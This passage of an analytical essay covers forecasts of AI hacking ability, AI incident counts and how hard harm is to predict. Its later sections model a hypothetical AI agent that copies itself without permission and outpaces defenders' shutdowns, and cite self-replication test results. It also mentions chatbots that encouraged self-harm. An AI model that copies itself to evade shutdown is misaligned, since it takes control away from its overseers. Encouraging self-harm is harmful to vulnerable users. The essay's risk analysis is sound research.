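The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a larger study by the firm Lyptus Research, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, had horizons of about three hours. Peters's trend gives 18 minutes for that month, which is 3.4 doublings too low.

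Almost all of this error came from the starting level. Projecting Lyptus's recent trend back to June 2025 gives a horizon of about 70 minutes, whereas Peters had measured six minutes. Peters had estimated most task lengths with AI help, had taken others from the winning times of elite hacking teams, and had given each model one attempt with a low limit on actions. The growth rate needed much less correction. Lyptus found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

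The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published its own series. AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, as an upper bound, and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast. In February 2026 the institute cut its estimate to 4.7 months, according to AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

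| Estimate | Period covered | Success rate | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Since 2019 | 50% | 5 |
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | Since 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 |

The Peters and Lyptus estimates of growth since 2019 differ by a factor of two, mostly because of the oldest models. Lyptus gives GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds. Projecting Peters's five-month doubling back to GPT-2 gives a thirtieth of a second, far shorter than any task in the test. The estimates for recent years are much closer.

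The institute's revision more than doubled the implied annual growth, from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Part of the change probably comes from starting the fit when reasoning models appeared. The new doubling-time estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so it didn't depend on one unusual result.

### The models that broke the trend

Results from two models soon suggested that even the faster estimate was too slow. The institute had measured an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. From there, an eight-month doubling time would give 28 minutes in April 2026, and a 4.7-month doubling time would give 41 minutes. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations that month, completed all six of the institute's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six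 on every attempt.

The institute can't say how far above the trend these models are, because its longest task takes 12 hours. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. In Lyptus's tests, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which is as much as ten months of progress at the recent rate. A forecast of hacking ability therefore also needs an assumption about how much attackers will spend on tokens.

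Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) avoids some of these limits by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known weakness, so the index is weaker evidence of how well it finds new weaknesses.

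Anthropic had also forecast that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came close within a month. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. However, those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview; a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, and Epoch AI considers it much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, probably caught up with it. If so, catching up took about a month less than the forecast's minimum.

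In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all the runs they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The test had taken five months to build. The UK's AI minister said nobody had expected it to be solved before 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

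Progress was faster than the institute expected, but the error can't be scored because the institute hadn't published its expectation as a dated forecast with a range. The result also doesn't extend the trend line, because a test that one model always fails and the next always passes shows only that ability crossed some level between the two, not how fast it is growing.

### Counting AI incidents

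Growth in hacking ability doesn't translate directly into growth in harm, so some researchers count harmful events instead. The AI Incident Database collects them, mainly from news reports. RockCyber cites Stanford University's annual AI Index report, which gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The 2024 count was 56% higher than in 2023. Another 56% increase would have given 364 in 2025, almost exactly the reported count.

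This would be an excellent forecast if the count measured harm. But a count of reported incidents is a product of three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported

Assuming the share of incidents reported stayed the same in 2025, the 55% rise in incidents would mean that harm per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled, or rose by 29% if use grew by 20%. The incident count alone can't show which happened.

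The count also keeps changing. TechRound gives 346 incidents for 2025 from the same database, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database's editors are still adding incidents from past years. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. At that pace the database would grow by 592 incidents a year, 64% more than the 2025 count, but many of the added incidents happened in earlier years. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton chose to search the local news there. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

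Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct the counts with methods from disease surveillance. They worked in three steps:

1. They estimated how long incidents take to reach the database and added the recent ones that were probably still missing. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days.
2. They divided the corrected counts by a measure of use. For self-driving cars, this was the number of miles driven autonomously in California.
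3. Where media attention distorted the counts, they adjusted for it using data on Google searches.

The team then looked for shifts between phases such as "rare", "rapid expansion" and "endemic". Self-driving cars were a good test because California requires companies to report every collision, so the team could compare the media-based figures with reliable ones. The database had only 75 incidents over more than ten years, and 57% of months had none. The team concluded that its statistical method, and others like it, can't determine risk without expert judgement.

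The paper's second case, deepfakes, shows how weak the measure of use can be. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the paper counted the GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs, giving older bookmarks less weight. A program's popularity among developers may have little to do with how often fraudsters use it.

Changes in reporting, such as a company's decision to publish data, can affect incident counts far more than changes in the company's product do. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, examined conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The database had two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the increase came from three broad entries, one of which used an OpenAI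 statement about its users. The true number of cases may well have risen too.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate use and harm separately and compare how fast each is changing. Harm per use is rising when harm grows faster than use. The researchers decline to classify a trend if experts can't agree on an estimate or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. This standard is reasonable, and many AI harms would currently fail it.

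Software vulnerabilities show the same effect. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May, after many of them gained access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for finding weaknesses, so the rise reflects both better AI and a much larger search, not less secure software.

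### Worms and self-copying agents

Epidemic models fit self-spreading software more closely than they fit adoption, because each infected computer really does infect others. On July 19, 2001, a worm called Code Red infected about 360,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver described its spread in 2002 with a logistic equation:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable computers already infected. Their fit gave K = 1.8 per hour, so infections doubled every 23 minutes at first, and the share went from 1% to 99% in about five hours. They fitted the curve after the outbreak, so the fit tests the curve's shape but not anyone's ability to forecast the spread.

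When the worm became active again on August 1, the fitted K was only 0.7, because many owners had repaired their computers and left fewer targets. A forecaster who reused July's rate would have expected infections to double every 23 minutes, but they took about an hour to double.

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical AI agent that copies itself without permission. Suppose each running copy creates new ones at a rate b, and defenders find and shut down copies at a rate d. While there is plenty of room to grow, the number of copies N follows

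dN/dt = (b − d)N

If each copy of an agent makes new copies at a rate of b per day and is shut down at a rate of d per day, it survives for 1/d days on average, so the reproduction number is R = b/d. If b = 0.2 and d = 0.25, R is 0.8, and one copy leads to an average of five in total, including itself, before the population dies out. If b rises to 0.3, R is 1.2, and the expected population doubles about every two weeks. Defenders can then lower R to 0.6 by finding copies twice as fast, without making the agent less capable.

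The AI Security Institute has measured part of the ability this would require. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although at that time it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. These success rates can't be read as reproduction numbers, because the tests are simplified and don't measure how often an agent would try to replicate or how quickly defenders would stop it. Without a known outbreak to estimate b and d from, nobody can score a forecast of this kind.

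### Why harm is harder to forecast than ability

Cyber defenders adapt to attacks, whereas a benchmark stays the same while models improve. Just as people stayed at home when COVID-19 cases rose, companies repair their software when attacks increase, and they can use the same AI models as the attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, so researchers already disagree about the balance before estimating how AI will change it.

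Experts also disagree more about the effects of stronger AI models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports how experts expected AI to change the number of attacks each group attempts. They moderately agreed that weaker models would bring real but limited gains. For the strongest models, some thought faster technical work would matter most, while others thought attackers would still hold back because more attempts raise the risk of getting caught. Extrapolating a time horizon can't settle this disagreement, since it only measures how well the technical work goes.

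Harm can also change abruptly while ability improves steadily. Take an attack with 32 steps, the number in the institute's simulated company network, and suppose the attacker has one try at each and the steps are independent:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An improvement from 90% to 98% per step looks small on a benchmark, but it turns an attack that almost always fails into one that succeeds half the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, which changes the numbers but usually not the pattern. The threshold for self-copying agents is even sharper. If R doubled every year from 0.25, one escaped copy would lead to 1.3 copies in total in the first year and two in the second, which would look reassuring. In the third year R would reach 1, and a little more improvement would let the population grow exponentially.

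Forecasters have very little data for fitting models of rare events. If the expected number of serious attacks doubles from two a year to four, there is still a 27% chance that the second year brings no more attacks than the first. If a type of catastrophe hasn't happened in four years, forecasters can't use that record alone to rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate as high as three every four years. They can check a time-horizon trend within months, but they have no outcomes for scoring forecasts of AI catastrophes, and even after decades it would be almost impossible to distinguish an estimate of 1% a year from one of 0.1%.
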